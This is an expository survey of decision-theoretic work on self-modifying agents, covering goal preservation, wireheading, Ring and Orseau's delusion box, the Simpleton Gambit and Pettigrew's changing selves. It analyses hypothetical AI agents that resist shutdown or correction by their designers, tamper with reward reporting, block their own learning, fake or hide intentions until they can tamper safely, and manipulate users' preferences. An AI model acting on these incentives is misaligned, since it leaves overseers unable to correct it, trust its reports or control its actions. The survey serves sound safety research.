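### Why a sophisticated agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 covers the sophisticated agent. If its first policy, π_1, maximises realistic value by u_1, then at every later step t, after any observations,

Q_realistic(h π_t(h)) = Q_realistic(h π_1(h)).

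Both sides use u_1, and h is the history produced by the agent's actions and those observations. However often the agent has rewritten itself, the policy it has after h chooses an action as good by u_1 as the one the original policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first action is the best available, by assumption. Suppose the action at step t is the best available but installs a policy that would not choose the best action after some observation. The agent could have done the same thing in the world and installed π_1 instead. That would have been better after that observation and at least as good after any other. Since the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, this alternative has a higher expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that the action at step t was the best. The new policy must therefore choose the best action at step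 t + 1, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

Hibbard (2012) had earlier used nearly the same model to prove, as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, that a self-modifying agent will always choose to keep its present policy. But he assumed that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, because otherwise it has no reason to go to the trouble. With this rule for ties, the naive agent in the table would also keep u_1, although it sees nothing wrong with u_2. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result therefore applies to ignorant agents too. Hibbard's result shows that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself, while Theorem 16 shows that no policy with the highest realistic value does any harm, however the agent breaks ties.

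The theorem protects the agent's behaviour, but not necessarily its utility function. Suppose the agent could install a function u_3 that scores AA, AB and BB as u_1 does but raises BA from 0 to 5. After sending A, the agent would send A again under u_3, so installing u_3 is worth 10 by u_1, the same as keeping u_1. After sending B, it would send A under u_3, which is worse by u_1 than sending another B. The agent can still install u_3 safely because it is about to send A.

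This is why the result holds only along the path the agent actually takes. Its later policies may behave badly after histories that its own choices rule out, and it has no reason to check those cases. But a fault could turn the first A into a B after the agent has installed u_3. The agent would then send A and score 0, whereas u_1 would have led it to send B and score 1. An agent that gave such faults some probability would keep u_1.

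The theorem also doesn't cover every way a goal can fail. A chess-playing agent that maximises realistic value won't rewrite its utility function to assign every position maximum utility, because it would then win fewer games. But Everitt and colleagues note that it might still tamper with the chess program that reports its wins. Their model also doesn't allow anyone else to change the agent. An agent judges outside changes by the same way of valuing the future. For example, the sophisticated agent accepts a loss of up to 9 to stop a program from overwriting u_1.

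### When the agent makes small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choices are only close to the best. They use the same model, with a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent can get at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. Their imperfect agent makes an initial choice whose expected utility is at most ε below the best possible. This ε limits the total size of the shortfall but does not specify how often the agent makes mistakes.

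They prove that by step t, the agent's expected loss from then on can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

This measures the loss from the point of view of step t. Viewed from step 1, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now can tolerate a much larger one later. The permitted loss grows exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum possible loss.

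To show that the bound is nearly exact, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that can earn 1 at every step by taking a good action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the agent's maximum discounted total is 10. It installs a series of policies that take the good action for 66 steps and then take a bad action, which earns nothing, forever. Measured from step 1, this plan lowers the total by less than 0.01, because discounted rewards after step 66 add almost nothing. Measured from step 67, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. With γ = 0.5, the switch to the bad action can come at step 9.

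Tětek and colleagues also study agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. The losses in the table are the largest possible for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, out of a maximum of 10.

| Imperfection | What ε limits | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | The shortfall in expected utility at step 1 | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
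| Wrong utility function | The error in the utility of any step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | The error in the probability of any set of next observations | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at any step |

An agent may also discount the future too steeply. Let γ be its discount factor, γ* the correct one, and k the number of steps in which γ halves the value of a reward. For γ close to 1, the loss is at most about (2 · γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*). If the agent uses 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.95, it loses at most about 8.5 out of a possible 20. This loss is large, but it doesn't grow with time.

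An agent with a mistaken utility function or mistaken beliefs doesn't get worse through self-modification, because it still chooses perfectly according to that function or those beliefs. Theorem 16 still applies, so the agent won't install a policy that it considers worse. However, it also won't correct its original error.

The contrast between agents that can and can't modify themselves depends partly on a definition. Tětek and colleagues assume that an imperfect agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best after every history. This excludes a fixed policy that takes the good action for 66 steps and then the bad one, even though that policy would also be within ε of the best at step 1. Their result is still a warning, because an agent that can rewrite itself may replace whatever kept its mistakes small.

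The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline this fast. The decline doesn't matter to an agent that really cares as little about the distant future as its discount factor implies, but it matters to people who care more and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. An agent that knew it was prone to mistakes might be more reluctant to modify itself, but its reasoning about its own mistakes could be mistaken too.

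### When other agents respond to its goals

Shulman's exception can arise without any mistakes. Suppose a neighbour can raid an agent's stores, and the agent would lose 4 units of utility while the neighbour would gain 3. If the agent retaliated, it would lose another 2 and the neighbour would lose 5. Under its current utility function, the agent won't retaliate, so the neighbour attacks. If the agent adds a term to its function that values revenge at 3, it will retaliate. A neighbour who knows this will stay away, and the agent will lose nothing.

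The agent gains, as judged by its original utility function, only if the neighbour believes the change is real. Otherwise the neighbour raids, the agent retaliates, and the agent loses 6 instead of the 4 it would have lost without the change. The change is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being believed is more than one in three.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception with a story about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers fear it and may turn it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This is the best choice under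 its original function, because it could make no paperclips if it were turned off. Later it gives itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, and lets potential blackmailers know.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its utility function can itself be how the machine produces more paperclips. This is their answer to the objection that the machine could adopt any behaviour that produces more paperclips and keep its old function. Their argument requires other agents to be able to observe the function, at least in part, and the machine to care how they treat it. In the story, the machine considers merely pretending to change, but decides against it because it would probably be caught.

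None of this contradicts the theorems. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications. A neighbour who reads the agent's goals before deciding whether to attack violates both assumptions. The agent in the story still judges every change by its current function, which is consistent with the argument for goal preservation. In the A/B game, an agent that could keep u_1 without penalty would still accept u_2 if doing so brought it anything worth more than 9 as measured by u_1.

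Once the machine's utility function has changed, the machine has the same reason to protect the new one. In the story, it worries that its former self left a hidden program to restore the old goals, and it spends considerable resources looking for one.

How much an agent changes its goals should depend on its surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI much more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, and one with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes. They suggest that AGIs competing with many equals on the edge of survival might give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function. This would conflict with the "strong orthogonality thesis", the view that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The prediction is based on informal reasoning, and whether it holds depends on how well such agents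 could read one another's goals and detect faked ones.

### Agents that stop their own learning

Goal preservation can also stop an agent from learning what to value, even if it was designed to do so. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by changing the agent's utility function, an agent that maximises realistic value will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

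The sandwich drone would have an incentive to stop learning if it scored every future by today's weights but recalculated those weights after each message. Suppose it is 60% confident that the customer wants the sandwich at work and 40% confident that the customer wants it at home. A message from the customer would make it 90% confident of one location or the other. For these numbers to be consistent, the chance that the message says "home" must be 37.5%.

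The drone's current weights assign a utility of 0.6 to a workplace delivery and 0.4 to a home delivery. Reading the message creates a 37.5% chance that the drone will fly to the home, which lowers its expected utility under those weights by 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075, so it would give up as much as 0.075 to block the message. The version Dewey proposed has an expected utility of 0.9 if it reads the message and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.3 to read it.

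Everitt and colleagues see a similar danger for exploration. Designers often make a learning agent sometimes act at random so that it doesn't get stuck with wrong beliefs about the world. These actions usually lower its expected utility according to its current beliefs, so it may remove the part of its program that produces them. And if the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function unless they have designed it not to.

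### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Some philosophers reject the argument for goal preservation, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as surviving, gaining resources and preserving their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

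A woman who wants to run a marathon but doesn't train is irrational, because she fails to take the means her goal requires. Suppose instead that she does everything the goal requires until she gives it up. She then no longer has to train, so there is no time when she has the goal and fails to take the means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the timing problem. They use "means-rationality" for how an agent pursues its ends and "ends-rationality" for which ends it chooses. If giving up the goal is a mistake, they place that mistake outside means-rationality.

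The argument is only that abandoning a goal does not break a rule of means-end reasoning. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and can still be rational.

A decision theorist can reply that deliberately giving up a goal is an action, and that the agent still has the goal when it chooses that action. In the A/B game, the agent that sends A and installs u_2 has u_1 when it decides. That choice is worth −1 under u_1, and the agent could have had 10. If the woman could take a pill that removed her wish to run, she would have to decide while she still wanted to run, and taking the pill would make her less likely to run. This reply doesn't apply to someone whose wish fades on its own, because she never chooses to give it up.

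In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents whose desires are selected at random. He finds that instrumental rationality still biases their choices towards preserving those desires. This is weaker than a requirement, so an agent might have other reasons to choose differently.

Someone might also defend goal preservation on moral grounds. An agent that believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to acquire a goal that would lead it to do it. A reply in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* accepts that such reasons are possible. But it points out that supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on these reasons here, because the thesis doesn't assume there are moral truths.

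Even if abandoning a goal is never irrational, many agents may still not do it. A program that ranks its actions by how well they serve its current goal will give a low rank to discarding that goal. Researchers have reported that some trained language models act in ways that tend to preserve their current values, though the theorems above don't describe how such models choose.

The decision theorist's reply depends on the agent scoring all later outcomes with the utility function it has when it makes the decision. A woman who takes the pill will be perfectly content not to run, so if she scored next year by what she will want then, she would have no reason to refuse the pill.

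## Judging the future by the utility function one will have then

Two of Heinisch's agents would take the pill, because they judge later outcomes by later utility functions. Let k be the present step, m the last step and h_i the history up to step i. The experienced-sum agent (Agent 2) chooses the action with the highest expected value of

Σ_{i=k}^{m} u_i(h_i),

where u_i is the function it will have at step i. The final-utility agent (Agent 3) instead maximises the expected value of

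Σ_{i=k}^{m} u_m(h_i).

The agent scores every step, including the present one, by the utility function it will end up with. Heinisch calls this the utility the agent derives in hindsight.

The two rules can disagree even about what to do now. The woman from the earlier example values a year of concerts at 5 and a year of gardening at 1, and her values will swap next year. If she can choose her activity in both years and follows the experienced-sum rule, she goes to concerts and then gardens, for a total of 10. Under the final-utility rule, that plan is worth only 1 + 5 = 6, because next year she will value this year's concerts at only 1. She therefore gardens in both years, although she would much rather be at a concert now.

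Heinisch rejected Agent 3 because it will switch to an easily satisfied utility function whenever it can, and it is likely to have the chance even in moderately complex environments. Agent 2 improves on the naive agent because it carries out its own plans. When it reaches step k + 1, the score for step k is in the past, and it continues to maximise the rest of the same sum.

But the sophisticated agent, which a commenter proposed later, also makes only plans that its future selves will carry out, so consistency is no reason to prefer Agent 2.

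### The Simpleton Gambit

Heinisch tested the agents on a thought experiment by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In it, an agent can have maximal utility at every future step if it agrees to become a simpleton, which takes the same default action forever. In Heinisch's version, accepting replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every possible future the maximal score, and has no other direct effect on the environment.

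If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the experienced-sum agent accepts exactly when, in expectation,

u_k(h_k if it refuses) − u_k(h_k if it accepts) < Σ_{i=k+1}^{m} [1 − u_k(h_i if it refuses)].

The left side is the immediate loss, which the agent still measures by its present function. The right side is the gain from scoring 1 at every later step. If nine steps remain after this one and the agent expects to score 0.6 at each if it refuses, accepting raises the later total from 5.4 to 9. The gain is 3.6, so the agent accepts if the immediate loss is smaller than that.

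It always will be, because a single step is worth at most 1. The agent has a reason to hesitate only if it has few steps left or already expects high utility at each step. If it expected 0.95 a step, the gain would be 0.45, and an immediate loss of 0.5 would make it refuse.

One reader objected that Agent 2 would steer itself towards "big, easy utility functions". Heinisch agreed that it would probably accept the gambit, depending on how many steps remained and how much it stood to gain or lose. So the complaint against Agent 3 also applies to Agent 2, except that a large enough immediate loss can deter Agent 2.

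To compare all four agents, suppose each looks after a greenhouse, and its present utility function scores every step by the health of the plants. The simpleton's default action is to do nothing, which would reduce the score from 0.6 to 0.1 a step. The table's last column covers a second case, in which the agent will become a simpleton at the next step whatever it does. It can install automatic watering now, which would lower the present step's score by 0.5 but raise the score of each later step from 0.1 to 0.4.

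| Agent | When it can refuse the change | When the change is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Expects to keep watering either way, so only side effects of the change matter to it | Doesn't install the system, because it expects to water the plants itself |
| Sophisticated | Refuses, because the plants would lose 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | Installs the system, gaining 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for 0.5 |
| Experienced-sum | Accepts, because it gains 3.6 and can lose at most 1 | Doesn't install the system, because later steps will score 1 even if the plants die |
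| Final-utility | Accepts whatever the immediate loss | Has no preference, because its final function scores every option the same |

Heinisch describes Agent 3 as paralysed in the second case, since its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The experienced-sum agent at least looks after the plants for one more step. It has no reason to care what happens to them after that, even though it can still act on their behalf now.

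LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a short reference entry, warns that an agent may accept the offer by mistake. For example, the greenhouse agent might lose its ability to act but keep its old utility function, and so get 0.1 a step instead of 1. If p is the probability that the offer is genuine, and we ignore any immediate loss, the experienced-sum agent should accept only if 9p + 0.9(1 − p) is more than 5.4, which requires p to be above about 0.56.

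The entry also claims that a utility-maximising agent would accept a genuine offer because accepting brings the highest possible utility. This is true of an agent that counts the promised reward as utility. The sophisticated greenhouse agent also maximises utility, but it refuses the offer because accepting would do nothing for the plants.

### A utility function that always returns 1

The gambit offers the agent one particular replacement. In Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, the agent can install any function with values between 0 and 1 whenever it acts. They call an agent "hedonistic" if it values an action a, which includes the choice of its next function u_{t+1}, at

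Q_hedonistic(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · [u_{t+1}(hao) + γ · V_hedonistic(hao)].

By Theorem 14, such an agent can do no better than to install the constant function u′ = 1 at every step. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Installing u′ achieves this total after any history. With γ = 0.9, for example, the maximum is 10.

The theorem holds whatever the agent does in the world while it installs u′, so the agent can behave arbitrarily badly as measured by the utility function its designers gave it.

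Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives rewards for making legal moves and for winning, and its original utility function is the latest reward. The designers hope it will look for good moves, but a bug also lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1. It then has maximal utility without playing well, and only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. Theorem 16 implies that a sophisticated agent would not type the command.

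Heinisch's Agent 2 follows a similar rule, but it scores the present step by the function it already has, while the hedonistic agent uses the one it is about to install. If typing the command wastes a move, Agent 2 counts the lost reward, but the hedonistic agent doesn't, because its new function gives the wasted move a score of 1.

This difference rarely preserves the original goal. If γ is 0.9 and Agent 2 expects a utility of 0.6 per step without the command, typing the command gains it 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6. This equals the gain over nine undiscounted steps and far outweighs the loss of one move.

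Agent 2 anticipates changes to its utility function and their effect on its later actions. The hedonistic formula evaluates each step by the utility function the agent will have then, but it predicts later actions as though the agent's policy would stay the same. Everitt and colleagues note that a version that predicted these actions correctly would satisfy an equivalent of Theorem 14. Better prediction keeps the naive agent from making harmful modifications, but it doesn't help the hedonistic agent, because that agent wants the change it foresees.

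The chess player's next actions are less certain. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it acts only to survive and keep receiving its score, and may be hard to stop. In milder cases it is indifferent to being shut down. The outcome depends partly on how the agent scores the time steps after a shutdown. It has a reason to resist if those steps count as 0, but not if they also count as 1.

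### Changing the observations instead

An agent can also get a high score without changing its utility function. If the chess player tampers with the program that reports its wins, its utility function still returns the latest reward, but that reward no longer depends on how its chess games turn out.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represent this possibility with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and its environment. Every observation passes through the box, which runs whatever program the agent writes for it. At first it passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of agent would do with it:

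- A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it observes, programs the box to report the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent makes the box produce the observations that count as success, if this is quicker than achieving the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, feeds itself a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, because it would learn nothing about the world behind it.

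The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box and r̄ the reward per step it expects if it doesn't use the box. Trying the box is worth more than P · 1 per step. Ignoring it is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at a lower P. If r̄ = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71. Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs.

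None of the four agents changes its utility function. The reinforcement-learning agent judges the box by its current function and finds it excellent, so protecting that function does not prevent the deception. Ring and Orseau point out that even Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program would use the box.

Everitt and colleagues use the word "wireheading" only for corrupting evidence or rewards and treat self-modification separately, while Heinisch uses the word for both. Hibbard connects the two through his result on self-modification, which implies that an agent whose utility function keeps it from deluding itself won't rewrite that function to allow self-delusion.

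An agent with a delusion box has a strong reason to stay as it is. In one of Ring and Orseau's cases, the environment can replace the agent's program with a simple one whose box always reports a reward of 0. In this case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an AI that can't yet tamper with its rewards but expects to be able to later. Such an AI would have a reason to preserve itself, gain power and hide its intentions until it could tamper safely. This argument applies to an AI that maximises its reward signal, but an AI that has learned to value the things its designers rewarded need not want the signal itself.

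### Adding up scores from different functions

The experienced-sum rule requires a forecast of later utility functions and a common scale for them. It adds their scores, so a score of 1 from u_2 must be worth as much as a score of 1 from u_1. Changing one function's zero point or unit may therefore reverse the agent's decision, though the same change would not affect the decision of an agent with a single function.

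The simpleton's function gives 1 to every future, which means only that it has no preferences among them. A function that gives 0 to every future describes the same indifference. But if the greenhouse agent uses 0 for the simpleton's scores, accepting the gambit loses 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 instead of gaining 3.6, so the agent refuses even though the simpleton is unchanged.

Theorem 14 has the same weakness when read as a claim about preferences. It correctly describes a program that maximises stored numbers, but it doesn't establish that an agent with no preferences is better off than one that partly satisfies its preferences.

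Giving each function's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1 puts the functions on a common scale, but only if each ranks some outcomes above others. The simpleton's function gives every outcome the same score, so it can't be rescaled this way. For the other functions, one would still have to argue that everyone's best outcome is equally good.

The problem also arises with ordinary preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can influence the preferences of the people they serve. Their "real-time reward" is the experienced sum, calculated with a person's changing functions instead of the agent's own. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He gives the first showing −100, but it changes him so that he gives each later showing +100.

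Suppose there are five steps and doing nothing scores 0. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so the system does it. Dividing all of the later Bob's scores by 10 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the total becomes −100 + 4 × 10 = −60, so the system does nothing. With these smaller scores, it would show him conspiracy theories only if there were more than eleven steps. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between Bob's two functions also depends on the numbers they chose.

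They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise a sum of this kind, usually with clicks or other engagement as the reward. Clicks provide a common unit, since a click from the later Bob counts the same as one from the earlier Bob, but the two Bobs might click equally often while caring about what they see to very different degrees.

A shift of the zero point matters most when a choice affects how many steps there will be, as in the earlier comparison of a long life with a short one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives an example using a version of AIXI that knows its environment, where death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. The paper proves that the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards range from 0 to 1, but seeks them out if rewards range from −1 to 0. The agent's utility function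 doesn't change in this model, so the result concerns only the zero point, but an experienced-sum agent has to choose a zero point for every function it might acquire.

The final-utility agent never adds scores from two utility functions within one future, but it needs a common scale to compare futures that end with different functions, as in the gambit. The sophisticated agent doesn't need one, because it scores every future by u_k.

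### Choosing goals that are easy to satisfy

If utility scores measured satisfaction in a shared unit, the experienced-sum rule would be easier to defend. Heinisch compares the gambit to the way people sometimes choose bliss over the power to achieve more, especially when they couldn't have achieved much anyway. Many people also pick goals partly for the happiness that achieving them will bring, as self-help books recommend.

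The opening post of the forum discussion *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* takes this idea much further. Its writer would rather give cake to someone who likes it than to someone who doesn't, and by the same reasoning it seems better to make a person like cake before giving them any. The writer concludes, with dismay, that one ought to change everyone so that they most value whatever is going to happen.

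A commenter replied with the example of a man who wants to climb Mount Everest. If someone offers to rewire him to enjoy lying on a sofa, that future enjoyment needn't persuade him, because he currently wants to reach the summit. He may also care about being happy later, but then his future happiness is one of the things he values now.

This reply also explains much of the behaviour that Heinisch mentions. Suppose the climber's current utility function assigns 10 to reaching the summit and 4 to being content next year. He will be content only if he reaches the summit or accepts the rewiring. If his chance of success is p, continuing to train is worth 14p and the rewiring is worth 4, so he should accept if p is below about 0.29. A climber with little hope of success can reasonably choose an easier goal without judging the choice by the utility function he will have later.

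The two rules lead to different choices when he has a good chance of reaching the summit. At p = 0.5, continuing is worth 7 by his current function, so he refuses the rewiring if he judges by that function. If he instead judges next year by the function he will have then, he accepts at every p below 1, even if he is 99% sure of success. This is because the rewired function gives the sofa the same 14 that he now gives to success and contentment together. Examples of people giving up on hopeless goals therefore don't support the experienced-sum rule over the sophisticated one. To support it, one would need examples of people willingly abandoning a goal they expect to achieve for something they don't already value.

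Another commenter pointed out that a machine built to make paperclips aims at paperclips, not at satisfying "my utility function", whatever that turns out to be. A function defined only in that way would be empty. Similarly, Theorem 14 implies that when the agent can pick any function, its rule no longer favours any action in the world over any other.

The experienced-sum rule is more appealing when the agent can't affect the change. If the woman will love gardening next year whatever she does, it seems reasonable for her to buy the garden plot. But the same forum discussion includes a man who learns that someone will rewire him tonight to want mass murder. Under the rule, he should buy knives today, while he can still do so without arousing suspicion, but most people would expect him to warn someone instead.

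The plot and the knives are both cheap to buy now, and a later self will value them highly, so the two sums can contain exactly the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the system's influence on Bob can even seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

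## Giving past, present and future utility functions a say

The man who will want murder tomorrow shouldn't plan by tomorrow's utility function alone, but it isn't obvious that people should always plan by today's. The best-known test case is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit a large estate in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He tells her that a man without these ideals would no longer be him, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke the document, but years later he asks her anyway.

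Suppose the young man assigns a utility of 10 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it, while the older man assigns them 2 and 8. If only present utilities count, the young man should sign the document. A sophisticated agent reasons this way and uses the document to bind his later self. But by the same rule, the older man should act on his own present utilities and get the document revoked if he can. Each self should therefore resist the other, and the rule gives the wife no reason to side with either.

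If only later utilities count, the young man shouldn't sign, and he should start protecting the estate from his own generosity while he still believes in being generous, a conclusion few people would accept.

If both functions count, whether he should sign depends on how much weight each gets. If the young man's function has weight α and the older man's has weight 1 − α, signing is worth 10α + 2(1 − α) and not signing is worth 8(1 − α), so he should sign if α is above 3/8.

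### A weighted sum over selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops the view that all of a person's utility functions count. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew says he came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. He took a long time to decide, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and choose on behalf of them all.

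In his model, a state s describes both the outside world, w_s, and the utility functions U_{s,1}, …, U_{s,n} that the person has at successive times in that state. The combined utility of doing a in state s is

U_G(a, s) = Σ_i α_{s,i} · U_{s,i}(a, w_s),

where the weights α_{s,i} are at least 0 and add up to 1. The person should choose the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · U_G(a, s).

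The probabilities P are the person's current ones, although the utilities come from past, present and future selves. Pettigrew defends this difference by comparing the person to someone deciding for a group. The members all want true beliefs, so none can complain if the decider relies on the best evidence available, but they don't all want the same outcomes, so a member whose wishes the decider ignores can complain. An average is a natural compromise because it stays within the range of the members' scores, and a score outside that range is worse for everyone. If two selves score an outcome at 3 and 10, a combined score of 12 is further from both than 10 is.

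The formula resembles the experienced-sum rule, except that each of Pettigrew's selves scores the whole life, not just its own step. He illustrates this with Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having written a book and very little about the process. Once the book is finished, she will stop caring about it. It seems reasonable to spend years working towards something one values throughout those years. But if each self scores only its own step, no self gets much of what it wants, so she shouldn't start. If each self scores the whole life instead, every writing self counts the finished book in favour of writing it.

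Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions. Conservation work would suit her current values, while police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and as a police officer she would come to value conformity much more.

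| Life | Aneri's score now | Her score later in that life |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α, police work is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7. With equal weights, police work is worth 6.5, which is more than conservation's 5. The sophisticated agent would choose conservation, because it gives its present function all the weight.

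Pettigrew distinguishes "local" utilities, which record what a person values at a time, from the "global" utilities that she should use to decide, and asks how the global ones should depend on the local ones. This is his reply to the objection that Aneri's present utility function already takes account of her later wishes, since it can include however much she cares about them. Economists who define utility by what a person chooses would recognise only global utilities, and would see the weighted sum as one form a present utility function might take. The distinction is easier to defend for the agent in the A/B game, because its local function is stored in its memory.

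### Experiences that change what one values

Aneri has to predict what police work will do to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't make such predictions. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what nothing else could have taught her, and personally transformative if it changes what she values. Having a child may be both. If so, a woman who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent doesn't know enough to assign that life a utility, or whether to use her current values or the ones parenthood would give her.

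Pettigrew treats the ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Since each state already includes the person's later utility functions, she can spread her probabilities over several possible ones. Suppose Aneri thinks that in the police she will either adapt, and score that life at 10, or fail to adapt and score it at 2. If q is her probability of adapting and she weighs her two selves equally, police work is worth

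0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × [10q + 2(1 − q)] = 2.5 + 4q.

This is more than 5 if q is above 0.625. She could estimate q by asking how other recruits turned out. Paul responds that deciding this way is inauthentic because it replaces a person's own view of her future with statistics about strangers. That may be a loss, but it doesn't show that the decision is wrong, and she would know less about her future if she ignored the statistics.

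The choice between old and new values remains, and it may not have the same answer every time. An earlier blog post by Pettigrew, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, contains three cases that seem to call for different treatment:

- A fan of Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list, but knows that he will have lost interest by then. He shouldn't pay, so his later utilities decide.
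- A liberal who expects to drift to the right can choose the immigration policy that will apply in 20 years. She should choose a liberal one, so her present utilities decide.
- Someone can accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years and will end a new friendship. She prefers the job now but will prefer the friendship by then. Both sets of utilities seem to matter.

The post explains these reactions by splitting utility into three parts. The first covers things people enjoy only while they are happening, such as a water slide, so only the self who is there should score them. The second covers things people value as parts of a whole life, such as a friendship, so the present self and all later selves should score them. The third covers what a person considers good or bad regardless of her own tastes. Only her present view counts for this part, because she regards a later change of mind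 as a mistake.

By this standard the nobleman should sign, since he thinks that giving the land to the peasants is just and that his older self will be wrong. But the older man will be equally sure that the young one was naive, so this treatment brings back the conflict between two present selves. The formula in the book doesn't distinguish between kinds of value in this way. It can give the liberal's later self a low weight, but not for being mistaken, because Pettigrew there denies that a single utility function is correct for everyone.

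Pettigrew says that Krister Bykvist's 2006 paper, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, comes closest to the weighted sum. Bykvist considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and will wish she were married if she doesn't. He argues that she should judge each life only by how she would feel about it while living it. Suppose that as a wife she would score marriage at 4 and single life at 6, and that as a single woman she would score single life at 3 and marriage at 8. On Bykvist's view, she should disregard the 6 and the 8, compare the 4 with the 3, and marry.

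The weighted sum restricts later selves in the same way. A later self contributes to a state only if it exists there, so selves who will never exist have no say. If Aneri joined the police, she would come to score conservation at only 1, but the sum leaves that number out. The restriction also means that different selves score the two lives, so it is especially important that they use the same scale.

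### Comparing one self's utilities with another's

The greenhouse agent's choice depended on an arbitrary decision to score the simpleton's life at 1 instead of 0. Pettigrew accepts that his sum is meaningless without a common scale and examines several ways to get one.

He rejects scaling each self's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, because a man with a vivid imagination could then raise the utility of an ice cream by thinking up worse tortures. Each new worst outcome would get 0, and the utility of every other outcome except the best would rise.

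Another method looks for outcomes that both selves value equally. Aneri's taste in ice cream won't change if she joins the police, so we might match her scores for eating chocolate and for eating vanilla across the two selves. But each score covers a whole life that includes the ice cream, and once she is a police officer she will value life as a police officer more, whichever flavor she eats. She can claim only that the gap between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the size of a unit but not the zero. That would be enough in a group with fixed membership, because moving one member's zero changes the total for every option by the same amount. It isn't enough here, because Aneri's choice of career determines which later self will exist.

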